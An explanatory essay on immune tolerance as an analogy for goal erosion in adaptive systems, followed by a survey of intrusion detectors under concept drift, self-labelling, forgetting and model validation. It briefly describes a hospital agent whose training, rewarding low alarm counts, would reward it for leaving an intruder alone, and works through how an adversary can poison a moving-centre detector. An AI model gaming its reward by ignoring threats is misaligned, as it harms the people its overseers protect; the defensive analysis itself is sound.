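T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest. There they meet other cells whose surfaces display short fragments of the body's own proteins, called *self-peptides*. A T cell dies if its receptor can't bind these displays at all, because it would be useless against infected cells, which display viral peptides in the same way. It also dies if it binds a self-peptide too strongly, a test called *negative selection*. Most studies find that 5% or fewer of the cells that enter these tests survive both, according to *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection* (Yates, 2014).

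The thymus could not test for reactions against the pancreas or the thyroid if it displayed only thymus proteins. A gene called AIRE partly solves this problem by making certain thymus cells produce proteins that otherwise occur only in other organs. Researchers discovered the gene by studying patients with a rare inherited disease in which the immune system attacks several glands. In the terms used for the hospital, the thymus is an evaluator, and the peptides it displays are a proxy for the whole body.

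Yates reviews a simple model of negative selection. Suppose the thymus displays N different self-antigens, and each receptor has a probability *r* of reacting to any given antigen, whether it comes from the body or from a microbe. This probability is the receptor's *cross-reactivity*. A receptor survives only if it reacts to none of the N self-antigens, so the share that survives is

(1 − *r*)ᴺ ≈ exp(−*r*N)

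where the approximation holds for small *r*. A broad receptor is more useful against new microbes but less likely to survive. The chance that a newly made receptor both survives and recognises a given foreign antigen is therefore about *r* exp(−*r*N). With N at 100,000, a million new receptors would give the following results:

| Cross-reactivity *r* | Share of receptors that survive | Surviving receptors that recognise a given new antigen |
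|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 74% | 2.2 |
| 0.00001 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 0.00003 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005% | 0.005 |

The best value of *r* is 1/N, because the derivative of *r* exp(−*r*N) with respect to *r*, (1 − *r*N) exp(−*r*N), is positive below that value and negative above it. At this peak, the share that survives is exp(−1), or 37%, whatever N is. The chance that no receptor matches a new antigen is then about exp(−3.7), or 2.5%. Tripling the cross-reactivity raises that chance to about 22%.

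In many studies, an estimated 20% to 50% of the cells that reach negative selection survive it, although one estimate is as high as 90% for one type of T cell. The 20% to 50% range fits the prediction, but this is suggestive evidence at most, because other processes could also remove about half of the cells.

In this model, adapting to new threats never weakens tolerance, but tolerance limits how broad each receptor can be. An animal with twice as many self-antigens would need receptors half as broad, so the same number of new receptors would give it half as many matches for each new microbe. The premise that a fixed part always leaves some threats unanswered therefore looks right here, though animals live with those gaps.

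### Self-reactive cells in healthy people

The model assumes that every T cell meets every self-antigen before it leaves the thymus. Mora and Walczak (2023), in *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance*, doubt that it has time to do so. A T cell spends four or five days in the thymus and meets about 500 cells that display peptides. By one estimate, it checks about 7,000 self-peptides in all, between 2% and 10% of the total.

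In the simple model, if *r* is 0.00001 and there are 100,000 self-antigens, 63% of new receptors react to at least one of them. If each cell is tested against only 7,000 self-antigens, 93% of cells survive, and 61% of the survivors still react to at least one that they did not meet. Deletion on that scale would therefore barely reduce the share of self-reactive cells.

Blood samples also suggest that deletion is incomplete. In *Clonal Deletion Prunes, but does not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) found that killer T cells recognising particular self-peptides were about as common in healthy people as those recognising foreign ones. They also counted T cells that recognise an antigen encoded on the Y chromosome, which is a self-antigen for men but not for women. Men had about a third as many of these cells as women, whereas thorough deletion would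 have left them with almost none. The men's cells did not respond normally to the antigen, however, so something other than deletion was restraining them.

The thymus might get by with a small sample of self-peptides if it could generalise from them, as a child learns grammar from a limited number of sentences. Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues tested this idea with a computer model in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* (2020). They began with an easier task, distinguishing English from Xhosa, a South African language. The model deleted every detector that reacted to any of fewer than 1,000 six-letter strings of English. The remaining detectors reacted more to Xhosa than to English strings outside that sample. This worked only with moderate cross-reactivity, because detectors that matched a single string could not generalise and those that matched nearly everything could not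 tell the languages apart.

With real peptides, the same method barely worked. Most HIV peptides were more similar to human peptides than to other HIV peptides, so removing detectors for some human peptides did little to spare the rest. The model did much better when Wortel and colleagues used a varied set of self-peptides instead of a random one. It is unknown whether the thymus also uses a varied set.

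Mora and Walczak doubt that any simple rule separates self from foreign peptides. They cite two studies, including one by Wortel and colleagues, that found only tiny statistical differences between the two kinds of peptide. They also argue that if such a rule existed, microbes whose peptides happened to pass as self would escape attack and spread until the rule no longer worked. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, with natural selection in place of a deliberate attacker.

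Mora and Walczak warn that the evidence against thorough deletion is indirect and might not hold up under closer study. In one puzzle they describe, computer programs can't tell from a receptor's sequence whether its cell passed or failed the tests. But some of the cells counted as failures may have died for unrelated reasons, and the programs analyzed the receptor's two chains only separately. Three years later, Sodi and colleagues still found "surprisingly limited" evidence that negative selection leaves functional gaps in the set of human T cells.

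Keeping some self-reactive T cells may be worth the risk of autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body. *Cross-Reactivity of TCR Repertoire*, a review of T cell receptors and transplantation, argues that evolution favoured avoiding gaps in the T cell repertoire over avoiding autoimmune disease, which it says affects about 1% of people. If that is right, the body needs other ways to restrain the self-reactive cells it keeps.

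### Restraints outside the thymus

One restraint is that a T cell needs two signals to activate. Its receptor must bind an antigen, and the cell displaying the antigen must provide a second signal, called *co-stimulation*. In 1987 Marc Jenkins and Ronald Schwartz showed that T cells that received the first signal without the second became unresponsive, a state known as *anergy*. Healthy tissue mostly doesn't provide the second signal, so a self-reactive T cell that meets its antigen there tends to become unresponsive.

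*Regulatory T cells* provide another restraint by suppressing other immune cells. Shimon Sakaguchi identified them in 1995. He took helper T cells from the spleens and lymph nodes of healthy mice, removed those with the surface marker CD25, and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. These mice developed autoimmune disease of the thyroid, stomach, pancreas, adrenal glands and joints. Mice that also received the CD25 cells soon afterwards did not develop the disease.

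The experiment showed that healthy mice carry T cells that can destroy their organs, and that a minority of other T cells suppresses them. In 2001, according to Karolinska Institutet's *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2025), Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced an autoimmune disease in a strain of mice to a mutation in a gene they named Foxp3. Mutations in the human version cause IPEX, a severe autoimmune disease. In 2003, Sakaguchi showed that Foxp3 controls the development of regulatory T cells. The three shared the 2025 prize.

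The number of cells that react may matter too. In a model that Mora and Walczak describe, T cells attack only when enough of them recognise the same antigen. Deletion might leave 10 to 30 cells for a typical self-peptide, while a foreign peptide would attract 50 to 100, so a threshold of about 40 would separate them. The group could then distinguish self from foreign reliably even if individual cells could not. Experiments have found thresholds of this kind. But some antigens start with ten or a hundred times as many matching cells as others. If a self-peptide began with 200 and lost half of them, the remaining 100 would still be enough to trigger an attack.

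Other theories hold that the immune system reacts to change. An antigen stimulates both attacking and regulatory cells, and when the antigen's level is steady, the two balance each other. A sudden increase upsets the balance and starts an attack. This would explain tolerance of antigens that are always present, but T cells keep responding to some lifelong infections, such as cytomegalovirus. Regulatory cells are only about 5% to 10% of helper T cells, and nobody has shown by calculation that this is enough to balance the attacking cells.

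These restraints act on whole groups of cells and can fail separately. Unlike deletion, they are reversible, so a silenced cell may become active again. It can then help fight a microbe that resembles the body, but because of that resemblance it may also attack the body.

### Antibodies that mutate during an infection

Unlike T cells, mature B cells can change their receptors. During an infection, some B cells gather in *germinal centres*, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen, where they mutate their antibody genes at a high rate. Cells with antibodies that are better at binding the microbe collect more antigen, get more help from T cells, and multiply.

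This stage best fits the argument that adaptation must change goals, because the mutations are random, the threat drives the selection, and the changes accumulate. Nothing in the competition for antigen, as just described, would stop an antibody from evolving to bind the body as well as the microbe.

Burnett, Langley and colleagues' *Germinal center antibody mutation trajectories are determined by rapid self/foreign discrimination* (2018) tested what happens when an antibody binds both self and foreign antigens from the start. The researchers engineered mice to have a version of the hen-egg protein lysozyme on all of their cells, which made it a self-antigen. A few of the mice's B cells carried an antibody that bound this protein and duck lysozyme about equally well, and these B cells were anergic. They then injected the mice with sheep blood cells coated in duck lysozyme and sequenced the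 antibody genes of individual B cells on later days.

The anergic cells became active and entered the germinal centres. By day 4, many had acquired mutations that greatly weakened binding to both proteins. By day 7, a different mutation was common. It cut binding to the self-protein tenfold and made binding to the foreign protein 2.6 times as strong. It was the only mutation in 31% of the self-reactive cells, compared with 1.7% of cells of the same type in mice that lacked the self-protein. By day 11, many cells had added one or two further mutations that strengthened foreign binding. The best antibodies bound duck lysozyme about 5,000 times as strongly as the self-protein.

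They also bound it about three times as strongly as the best antibodies from mice without the self-protein. Having to avoid the body had pushed the cells onto a different path, which led to better antibodies. A constraint can't improve a search that always finds the best answer available, but evolution by small steps can get stuck on a mediocre answer, and a constraint may happen to steer it elsewhere.

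Researchers have found the same process, called *clonal redemption*, in people. They studied three antibodies from healthy volunteers, one against a foreign blood group and two against the virus in the smallpox vaccine. When they reversed all the mutations to recreate each antibody's ancestor, the ancestor bound strongly to normal human B cells. A single mutation removed this self-binding in two of the ancestors and reduced it in the third. The mutation in the third also weakened binding to the virus, but other mutations made up for the loss. *B cells in the balance* (Young, Lau and Burnett, 2022) lists the response to malaria as another example.

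### When no mutation separates microbe from body

Redemption requires a difference between the two antigens that a mutation can exploit. In *Conformational diversity facilitates antibody mutation trajectories and discrimination between foreign and self-antigens* (2020), Burnett, Schofield and colleagues removed that difference by coating the sheep cells with the mice's own version of lysozyme. In the germinal centres, 60% of the self-reactive cells then carried a mutation that abolished measurable binding to this lysozyme. The mice remained tolerant of the protein, but their response to the "microbe" mostly failed, with only a tenth as much antibody against the protein as in mice for which it was foreign.

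The same study included two foreign proteins that differed from the self-protein at a single point on the surface where the antibody binds. The structure around that point was flexible in one protein and rigid in the other. Against the flexible protein, the best antibodies reached a 1,900-fold preference for foreign over self. Against the rigid one, the most common mutation gave a preference of about 200-fold and weakened foreign binding fivefold. So how much foreign binding antibodies lose by avoiding self depends on fine details of the foreign protein.

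HIV may exploit this. It covers itself in sugars made by the host's own cells, and Young and colleagues report that some of the rare antibodies that work against many strains of HIV can't stop binding these sugars without also binding the virus less well. They call such antibodies "unredeemable". Broadly effective HIV antibodies arise more readily in people with lupus, an autoimmune disease in which tolerance is already weak, and in animals given HIV antigens together with drugs that relax tolerance. Here better protection does come with weaker tolerance. In most such cases, however, the immune system stays tolerant and doesn't produce the antibody.

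How the germinal centre selects against self-binding B cells is still unclear. Peters, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of germinal centre control in modulating cross-reactive antibody responses*, found a distinctive pattern of gene activity in self-reactive B cells. The pattern shifted as mutations reduced the cells' self-binding, even when those mutations also weakened their binding to the foreign antigen. Mutation alone may not be enough to control self-reactivity. In *Suppressive might of a few*, a computer simulation, B cells were equally likely to gain or lose self-reactivity through mutation, and this did not control self-reactivity without help from regulatory T cells.

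The mouse experiments also used a favourable self-antigen, because the lysozyme was on every cell in the body, including those next to the mutating B cells. A protein that occurs only in the heart might be absent from germinal centres, in which case there would be no selection there against antibodies that bind it.

T cells have a related problem with proteins confined to one tissue. Legoux and colleagues (2015), in *CD4+ T Cell Tolerance to Tissue-Restricted Self Antigens*, found that mice had no steady tolerance to an antigen in the pancreas. For antigens in the lung and intestine, tolerance depended on regulatory T cells, and repeated exposure to the antigen broke it. Tolerance that came from deleting T cells survived the same treatment. In these mice, whether repeated challenge wore down the constraint depended on how the body enforced it.

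### How tolerance fails

*Molecular mimicry* is a resemblance between a microbe's molecules and the body's own that can lead an immune response against the microbe to damage the body. *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning, carries molecules nearly identical to some on human nerve cells. According to Burnett and colleagues' 2018 paper, fewer than 0.1% of infected people make cross-reactive antibodies that lead to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, so tolerance almost always holds despite the close match. Streptococcal infections can lead to rheumatic heart disease in a similar way.

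The Epstein-Barr virus, which infects most people and stays in their B cells for life, offers stronger evidence that adapting to a threat can undo tolerance. *Longitudinal analysis reveals high prevalence of Epstein-Barr virus associated with multiple sclerosis* (Bjornevik, Cortese and colleagues, 2022) used records and blood samples from more than 10 million young adults in the US military. The risk of multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system attacks the insulation of nerve fibres, rose 32-fold after infection. Of 801 people who developed the disease, only one had no sign of the virus in the last sample taken before the disease began.

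Lanz, Brewer and colleagues (2022) traced one possible mechanism in *Clonally expanded B cells in multiple sclerosis bind EBV EBNA1 and GlialCAM*. They isolated an antibody from a patient's spinal fluid that bound both a viral protein and a protein found in the brain and spinal cord. Its unmutated ancestor bound only the viral protein, so this antibody gained self-binding through mutation, whereas the redeemed antibodies lost it. If the goal is to spare the body, adaptation eroded that goal in this case. But one antibody does not explain a whole disease, and most people who carry the virus never develop multiple sclerosis.

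In lupus, Epstein-Barr virus may act on the B cells it lives in. In *Epstein-Barr virus reprograms autoreactive B cells as antigen-presenting cells in systemic lupus erythematosus*, Younis and colleagues (2025) found the virus in roughly 1 in 400 of patients' B cells, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 in healthy carriers. Their evidence suggests that the virus switches on genes that help self-reactive B cells recruit T cells. This would differ from mimicry, because the virus would change the cells directly instead of leading them to attack the wrong target.

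Doctors sometimes weaken tolerance on purpose. Tumours consist of the patient's own cells, and the usual restraints on T cells help protect tumours. *Checkpoint inhibitors* are drugs that block some of these restraints. Larkin, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues (2019) followed patients with advanced melanoma for five years in *Five-Year Survival with Combined Nivolumab and Ipilimumab in Advanced Melanoma*. The patients took the checkpoint inhibitors nivolumab, ipilimumab or both. Severe side effects occurred in 23% of patients on nivolumab alone, 28% on ipilimumab alone, and 59% on both. Many side effects of these drugs are autoimmune, such as inflammation of the bowel or liver. But 52% of patients on both drugs were alive after five years, compared with 26% on ipilimumab alone.

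The drugs release self-reactive cells that the patient already had before treatment, as removing the CD25 cells did in Sakaguchi's mice. The body must therefore restrain these cells continuously, and the absence of autoimmune disease in a healthy person is little evidence of what would happen if it stopped.

### What the immune system's goal is

Whether any of these failures counts as erosion depends on what the immune system is supposed to do. In the traditional *self/non-self model*, it should attack what is foreign and spare what belongs to the body. The model fits the thymus well, but the immune system also tolerates food, harmless gut bacteria and, during pregnancy, a foetus that gets half its genes from the father. And the body would be better off if the immune system attacked a tumour, even though a tumour is self.

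Polly Matzinger proposed an alternative in *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family* (1994), the *danger model*, in which the immune system responds to signs of damage. Injured or distressed cells release alarm signals that lead other cells to provide the co-stimulation T cells need to attack. Food and foetuses don't trigger these signals, so the immune system leaves them alone. Critics point out that the body can reject a transplanted organ long after the surgical wound has healed, which the organ's foreignness explains more easily.

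Suppose a virus damages the heart, and T cells then attack a heart protein. Under the self/non-self model, they have attacked the wrong target. Under the danger model, they have responded correctly to a real sign of damage, though the result is harmful. But removing what is foreign and preventing damage may both be proxies, because natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced.

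Metcalf and Graham (2018), in *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs*, take survival and reproduction as the standard. In their model, an immune system that detects more infections also raises more false alarms against the body. If *s* is the share of infections it detects and *a* is its rate of false alarms, then

*s* = 1 − exp(−γ*a*)

where γ measures how different microbes are from the body. With γ at 4, a false-alarm rate of 10% allows the animal to detect 33% of infections, and a rate of 50% allows it to detect 86%. The best balance depends on how common infections are and how much harm each kind of error does. The model has two good solutions, one that detects a lot and responds mildly, and one that detects less and responds hard. Metcalf and Graham suggest that the costs of raising young push females towards the first, which may help explain why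 women respond more strongly to vaccines and have more autoimmune disease.

This standard does not require perfect tolerance. An inherited design that gives a few people autoimmune disease can be the best one available if it saves more people from infection. But if an infection leaves someone with a lasting immune attack on the brain, that person's immune system serves survival less well than before, and the change was not needed for survival. This fits the definition of erosion, although the standard has not changed and the inherited design may still favor survival on average.

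No cell represents this standard, the animal's survival. A B cell multiplies when it captures antigen and gets help from T cells, and a regulatory T cell suppresses its neighbours when it receives certain signals. Neither can reject a mutation because of its long-term effects, as the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem refuses a bad change to itself. Inherited genes such as AIRE and Foxp3 keep the cells useful to the animal. Natural selection adjusted these genes over many generations, as animals with harmful variants died or left no offspring. The immune system is therefore poor evidence about agents that have their own goals, but better evidence about systems in which an outside process sets the standard and internal checks enforce it.

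The immune system has advantages that few engineers could copy. The body can discard 95% of its developing T cells, but a hospital would not build twenty agents to keep one. A bad mutation in a B cell usually harms only that cell's clone, which is also disposable, while a bad update to the hospital's agent affects every ward. The body's genes also specify most of its self-antigens and stay almost the same for life, so the thymus can keep testing new T cells against samples of what it has to protect. A computer network has no such stable reference, because its normal activity keeps changing.

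## Intrusion detection when normal activity keeps changing

The hospital's agent needs an intrusion detector that raises an alarm at signs of an attack, because its decision to isolate a ward depends on an estimate of how likely an attack is.

A *signature-based* detector compares activity with patterns from known attacks, such as a string of bytes from a piece of malware. It is usually reliable for those attacks but misses most others. An *anomaly-based* detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something differs too much from it. It can catch a previously unseen attack, but it also raises alarms about harmless changes, such as a new scanner.

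A *specification-based* detector uses hand-written rules for what each program or device may do. One rule might allow infusion pumps to contact only the pump server and the update server. In the invented attack, the malware arrived through the pumps' own software updates, so this rule would have missed its arrival but caught an infected pump trying to reach other machines. People have to write these rules for every device and revise them when the devices change.

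Many recent detectors are classifiers that learn from human-labelled examples of harmless traffic and attacks. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, note that learned detectors have exceeded 95% accuracy in controlled tests. Those tests usually assume that future traffic will resemble the training data.

### Detectors modelled on the immune system

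Some early anomaly detectors imitated the way the thymus selects T cells. *Artificial Immune Systems* (Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin, 2010) describes one called Lisys. It generated detectors at random, deleted any that matched a recorded sample of normal activity, and used the rest to look for attacks.

This method has two weaknesses. First, the number of detectors it needs grows exponentially with the number of features they examine. If each feature has ten possible ranges and each detector covers one combination of them, three features require 1,000 detectors and ten require 10 billion. Second, the method learns what is normal only once. When the network changes, the remaining detectors start to match harmless activity, and the false alarms can make the system useless. Greensmith and colleagues conclude that the method suits only small problems in which normal activity is unlikely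 to change.

Engineers also used B cells as the model for *clonal selection* algorithms, which copy the best available solution many times with random mutations and keep the best copies. These algorithms found uses in pattern recognition and optimisation. But the first generation of artificial immune systems did no better than existing methods, so some researchers went back to immunologists for better models. A four-year project that began in 2004 drew on Matzinger's danger model and produced the *dendritic cell algorithm*, which checks for signs of trouble in the surrounding system before it treats something unfamiliar as an attack. By 2010 the algorithm had achieved low false-alarm rates in several applications.

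### Changes in traffic, in evidence and in policy

Lisys had trouble with *concept drift*, which is change over time in the data a detector sees, or in the relation between those data and the right label. In the usual notation, *x* stands for the observed features of some activity and *y* for its label, harmless or malicious. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, a study of malware detection, list three kinds of drift:

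- In *covariate shift*, p(*x*) changes, so the detector sees a different mix of activity. A new scanner at the hospital might send much larger files.
- In *label shift*, p(*y*) changes, so attacks become more or less common.
- In *concept shift*, p(*y*|*x*) changes, so the same activity now means something different. If the hospital hires radiologists in Australia, a login from there at three in the morning is no longer strong evidence of an attack.

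Label shift can matter even if attacks look the same as before. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless connections. If one connection in 100 is an attack, half of the detector's alarms are genuine, but if attacks fall to one in 1,000, only 9% are.

Alam and colleagues point out that these effects are hard to separate in a limited sample, so security researchers usually call all of them concept drift. The question of goals also requires distinguishing the hospital's security policy from what the detector has learned about suspicious traffic. The policy defines what is forbidden and is the goal the detector is supposed to serve, while what the detector has learned is only a proxy for it. When the radiologists arrive, the policy that only authorised staff may open records stays the same, but the detector needs a new proxy. If the hospital instead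 bans staff from opening records on their own phones, the goal has changed.

The phone ban also changes p(*y*|*x*). A detector that learns from labels can't distinguish the ban from the arrival of the radiologists, because in both cases it receives new labels for familiar traffic. The two cases differ in why the labels changed, which only the hospital knows.

Most detectors only raise alarms and have no goals, so their decline, like the forgetting of skills, is only indirectly relevant to goal erosion. But a detector that gets worse can help erode the goals of an agent that learns from it. If the hospital rewards its agent for keeping the number of alarms low, and the detector has learned to treat an intruder's traffic as normal, training will reward the agent for leaving the intruder alone.

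Drift can badly damage the proxy. Gupta and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) with recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. A detector trained on CIC-IDS 2017, a public dataset of simulated attacks, scored 0.99 on that dataset and 0.61 on its 2018 successor, although the types of attack were largely the same. The datasets come from different networks, one with 10 victim machines and the other with 420, so time alone did not cause the drop. But the score also fell from 0.96 to 0.687 between July and August on traffic from a single internet provider.

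### A detector with a moving centre

A simple model, invented here as an illustration, shows what a detector risks by keeping up with such changes. It represents each connection as a point and accepts the point as normal if it lies within a distance *R* of a centre *c*. After accepting a point *x*, it moves the centre a fraction *h* of the way towards it:

new *c* = *c* + *h*(*x* − *c*)

An accepted point is at most *R* from the centre, so it moves the centre by at most *hR*. If *R* is 10 and *h* is 0.01, the centre moves by at most 0.1.

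Now suppose normal activity moves steadily in one direction by *v* per connection, perhaps because a clinic keeps extending its evening hours. The centre falls behind until the gap is *v*/*h*, at which point each update moves it by *h* × *v*/*h* = *v* and the gap stops growing. The detector continues to accept normal activity only if this gap is no larger than *R*, so the fastest change in normal activity it can follow is *hR*, or 0.1 per connection.

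The same number limits how fast an adversary can move the centre with one-sided input. On the first day, the detector would raise an alarm about activity 30 units from the centre. After as few as 200 accepted connections that all pull the centre towards that activity, it could have moved 20 units, and the detector would accept the activity. A larger *h* lets the detector follow faster changes in normal activity but also makes it easier to mislead. Setting *h* to 0 prevents this attack but also stops the detector from adapting.

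If the clinic and the adversary produce the same sequence of points, the detector ends up with the same centre. The hospital cannot tell from the points alone which of the two produced them, so it would need other information, such as the clinic's timetable. In both cases *R*, *h* and the security policy stay the same, but in the adversary's case the detector accepts activity that the policy forbids.

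A longer memory makes the detector harder to mislead. If the centre is the average of every point accepted so far, the *n*th point moves it by at most *R*/*n*, and the total possible movement grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A detector that starts with 1,000 points then needs about 6,400 more, instead of 200, before its centre can move 20 units. But legitimate change takes just as long to move the centre that far. Kloft and Laskov (2010) make the same point about unlimited memory in their mathematical analysis, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*.

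Kloft and Laskov also prove that capping the adversary's share of the data limits how far the centre can move. In the illustration, let a share *s* of the accepted points pull as hard as possible in one direction while the rest stay at the original centre. The two pulls balance when the centre has moved a distance *d* for which *sR* = (1 − *s*)*d*, which gives

*d* = *sR*/(1 − *s*)

With *s* at 10%, the centre settles at most about 1.1 units from where it started, however long the adversary continues. The hospital could perhaps enforce such a cap on *s* on its wards, where it knows every device, but this would be harder on a public booking website, where strangers send most of the traffic.

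### Noticing drift and choosing data

Most adaptive detectors repeatedly look for drift, choose new data, obtain labels if needed, retrain, test the new model and replace the old one. Each step can leave the detector serving the policy less well.

*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents DriftXpert, a system that detects drift without labels. It sorts its internal representations of past traffic into clusters and calculates how far points usually lie from the centre of their cluster. It then checks whether unusually distant points have become more common. In the cluster that changed most in one large company's network, 19% of recent points were unusually distant, compared with 0.9% of earlier ones.

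Such a comparison shows that traffic has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous or whether a new model would do better. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, examined 250 drift alarms in simulations and compared the old and new models afterwards. The size of the traffic change was almost unrelated to how much the new model helped, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. The new model helped more where the old one had recently become less accurate. Measuring accuracy requires labels, so a system that detects drift without them lacks the more useful information.

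Some detectors also adjust their alarm threshold to recent activity. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to keep learning while in use. It scores each event by how surprising it is and, in every 15-minute window, sets the threshold at the average score plus two standard deviations. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold is 2. During a major software installation, the average might rise to 2 and the standard deviation to 1, which would raise the threshold to 4. A forbidden event with a score of 3 would then go unnoticed, even though the policy against it had not changed.

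METANOIA monitors which programs on a computer read files, start other programs or contact outside addresses. It keeps a memory of unusual but harmless behaviour to avoid forgetting it. Choosing what to store creates what Ying and colleagues call a "discrimination paradox". A system that could reliably tell which unusual behaviour was harmless would have no detection problem left to solve, but one that can't may memorise an attack as harmless.

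METANOIA uses fixed rules to decide which behaviour to memorise. Every outside connection starts with a suspicion score of 1, and every program and file starts with 0. Suspicion spreads when a program reads suspicious data or starts another program, fading slightly at each step. Only unusual programs with low suspicion enter the memory. Learning cannot change these rules, but they are only a proxy for whether a program is malicious. A legitimate program that constantly makes outside connections remains suspicious, so METANOIA never memorises its behaviour and may continue to raise false alarms about it.

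Ying and colleagues tested METANOIA on six datasets of simulated attacks from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each dataset covers about one to two weeks.

| System | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning without METANOIA's safeguards | 0.018 | 1.00 |
| KAIROS, an earlier detector | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| METANOIA | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Continual learning alone was nearly useless, with an average of 340 false alarms per dataset. METANOIA averaged 6.7, though more than half of its alarms were still false. The comparison with KAIROS is less certain, because Ying and colleagues relabelled the data and KAIROS did worse than in its own paper. In five datasets, no program involved in the attack entered METANOIA's memory. In the sixth, the logs did not record programs starting other programs, so suspicion could not spread properly and 12 items from the attack entered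 the memory. The fixed rules therefore protected the memory only when the logs were complete.

A detector that relies on people for labels also needs a way to select the data they label. A common method is to pick the cases it classifies with the least confidence. Gupta and colleagues found that this missed some rare attacks entirely, because a detector can misclassify them with high confidence. Their system, NetGuard, picks traffic that is typical of the new data but unusual in the old, and adds synthetic examples of rare attacks. This raised the overall F1 score on the 2018 dataset from 0.60 to 0.86. The score for attacks on web applications, which are rare, rose from 0.04 to 0.50, still well below the overall score.

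### Detectors that label their own data

Human analysts are scarce, and automated systems that run suspicious files in isolation have long queues, so labels often arrive late. One workaround is *pseudo-labelling*, in which a detector trains on its own confident predictions as if they were correct labels.

DroidEvolver was an early detector of this kind for Android malware. It combined several simple models to classify each new app, then updated them using its own labels, so it needed no human labels after its initial training. According to Alam and colleagues, a later study tested it with a more realistic proportion of malware and found that its performance collapsed. Training on its own incorrect labels had made the detector worse. An improved version still declined quickly when it relied only on its own labels.

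Another invented example shows how this can happen. A detector gives each app a danger score and sets its threshold at 50, halfway between the average score of harmless apps, 20, and the average score of malware, 80. A new batch contains 100 harmless apps that score 20, 10 familiar malicious apps that score 80, and 10 malicious apps of a new kind that score 45. With correct labels, the average for malware would fall to 62.5 and the threshold to about 41, which would catch the new kind. But the detector labels the new kind harmless, so the average for "harmless" apps rises to 22.3. The threshold then rises to 51.1 when it should have fallen, and the detector will now also miss malware that scores 51.

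Pseudo-labelling can work when change is gradual. If the new malware had scored 60 at first, the detector would have labelled it correctly and lowered its threshold before malware with lower scores arrived. Alam and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that the errors of self-training are limited under gradual change. Their method, ADAPT, uses different confidence thresholds for harmless and malicious files, because malware tends to change faster. It also includes the original, human-labelled data in every round of training, so the detector never trains only on its own labels. ADAPT outperformed competing methods on five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF files. But attackers have a reason to make sudden changes, which pseudo-labelling handles least reliably.

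### Forgotten attacks

When a detector learns from new data, it may get worse at detecting old attacks. Zha and colleagues trained detectors on some of the attacks in CICIDS-2017, the 2017 dataset above, and then updated them with labelled examples of different attacks. (DriftXpert also uses labels, except when checking for drift.) The table shows the share of attacks each version detected.

| Method | Old attacks | New attacks |
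|---|---|---|
| No update | 100% | 40% |
| Ordinary further training | 10% | 98% |
| OWAD, which limits changes to important parameters | 80% | 36% |
| A-NIDS, which trains on synthetic copies of old traffic | 64% | 98% |
| SSF, which trains on a selected set of samples | 99% | 57% |
| DriftXpert | 75% | 99% |

Ordinary training produced a detector that looks excellent when tested only on recent attacks. DriftXpert, which keeps its internal representations close to the old model's, had the best balance between detecting old and recent attacks but still missed a quarter of the old ones.

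In the company's network, DriftXpert detected 96% of old attacks after the update. But it wrongly raised alarms about 20% of old harmless traffic, compared with 3% for a model trained only on the old data. It kept its ability to detect old attacks at the expense of recognizing old harmless traffic. Zha and colleagues exclude drift that attackers cause deliberately, so these results do not show how well the system would work if someone tried to mislead it.

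Forgetting is harmless if an attack can never return, for example because the hospital has scrapped the pumps it exploited. Otherwise, forgetting makes the detector worse at enforcing an unchanged policy. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) studies attacks that do return, using recordings from a laboratory fibre-optic network under six attacks, such as jamming signals of different strengths. Each attack appeared in turn, and then the sequence repeated. A detector that never updated recognised the first attack when it came back but none of the others. A detector that kept learning adapted to each attack, but its accuracy fell again whenever an old one returned.

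Knapińska and Furdek then stored examples of past attacks. When accuracy fell below 90%, they replaced some of the harmless examples in the next update with stored attacks, so that attacks made up half of the update. The detector recovered 13.5 updates sooner on average. When they also added a layer to the neural network, it recovered 37% faster than with the extra layer alone. The method requires someone to label the recent data correctly and identify which old attack has returned, and both are harder during a real attack than in a laboratory.

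### Testing a new model before it replaces the old one

The last safeguard is *conditional validation*, installing a new model only if it passes a test against the old one. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied a version that compares the two models on only 32 labelled connections, half of them attacks. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of attacks a detector catches and the share of harmless connections it lets through.

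In one experiment, the traffic did not change, so there was nothing to gain from an update. The old model had learned from 2,000 examples of attacks and 2,000 of harmless traffic. The table shows how balanced accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with never updating.

| Update policy | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always install a model trained on 512 examples of each kind | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
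| Install the same model only if it does better in the test | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Always install a model trained on 2,000 examples of each kind | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The test prevented most of the harm when the new model had learned from less data than the old one. When both had learned from the same amount, there was no harm on average and the test had no measurable benefit, even in experiments with drift. In thirteen replays of recorded traffic in its original order, always installing the new model never did worse than never updating. This is evidence against the idea that each round of adaptation usually makes a detector worse, though thirteen replays can't rule out that it sometimes does.

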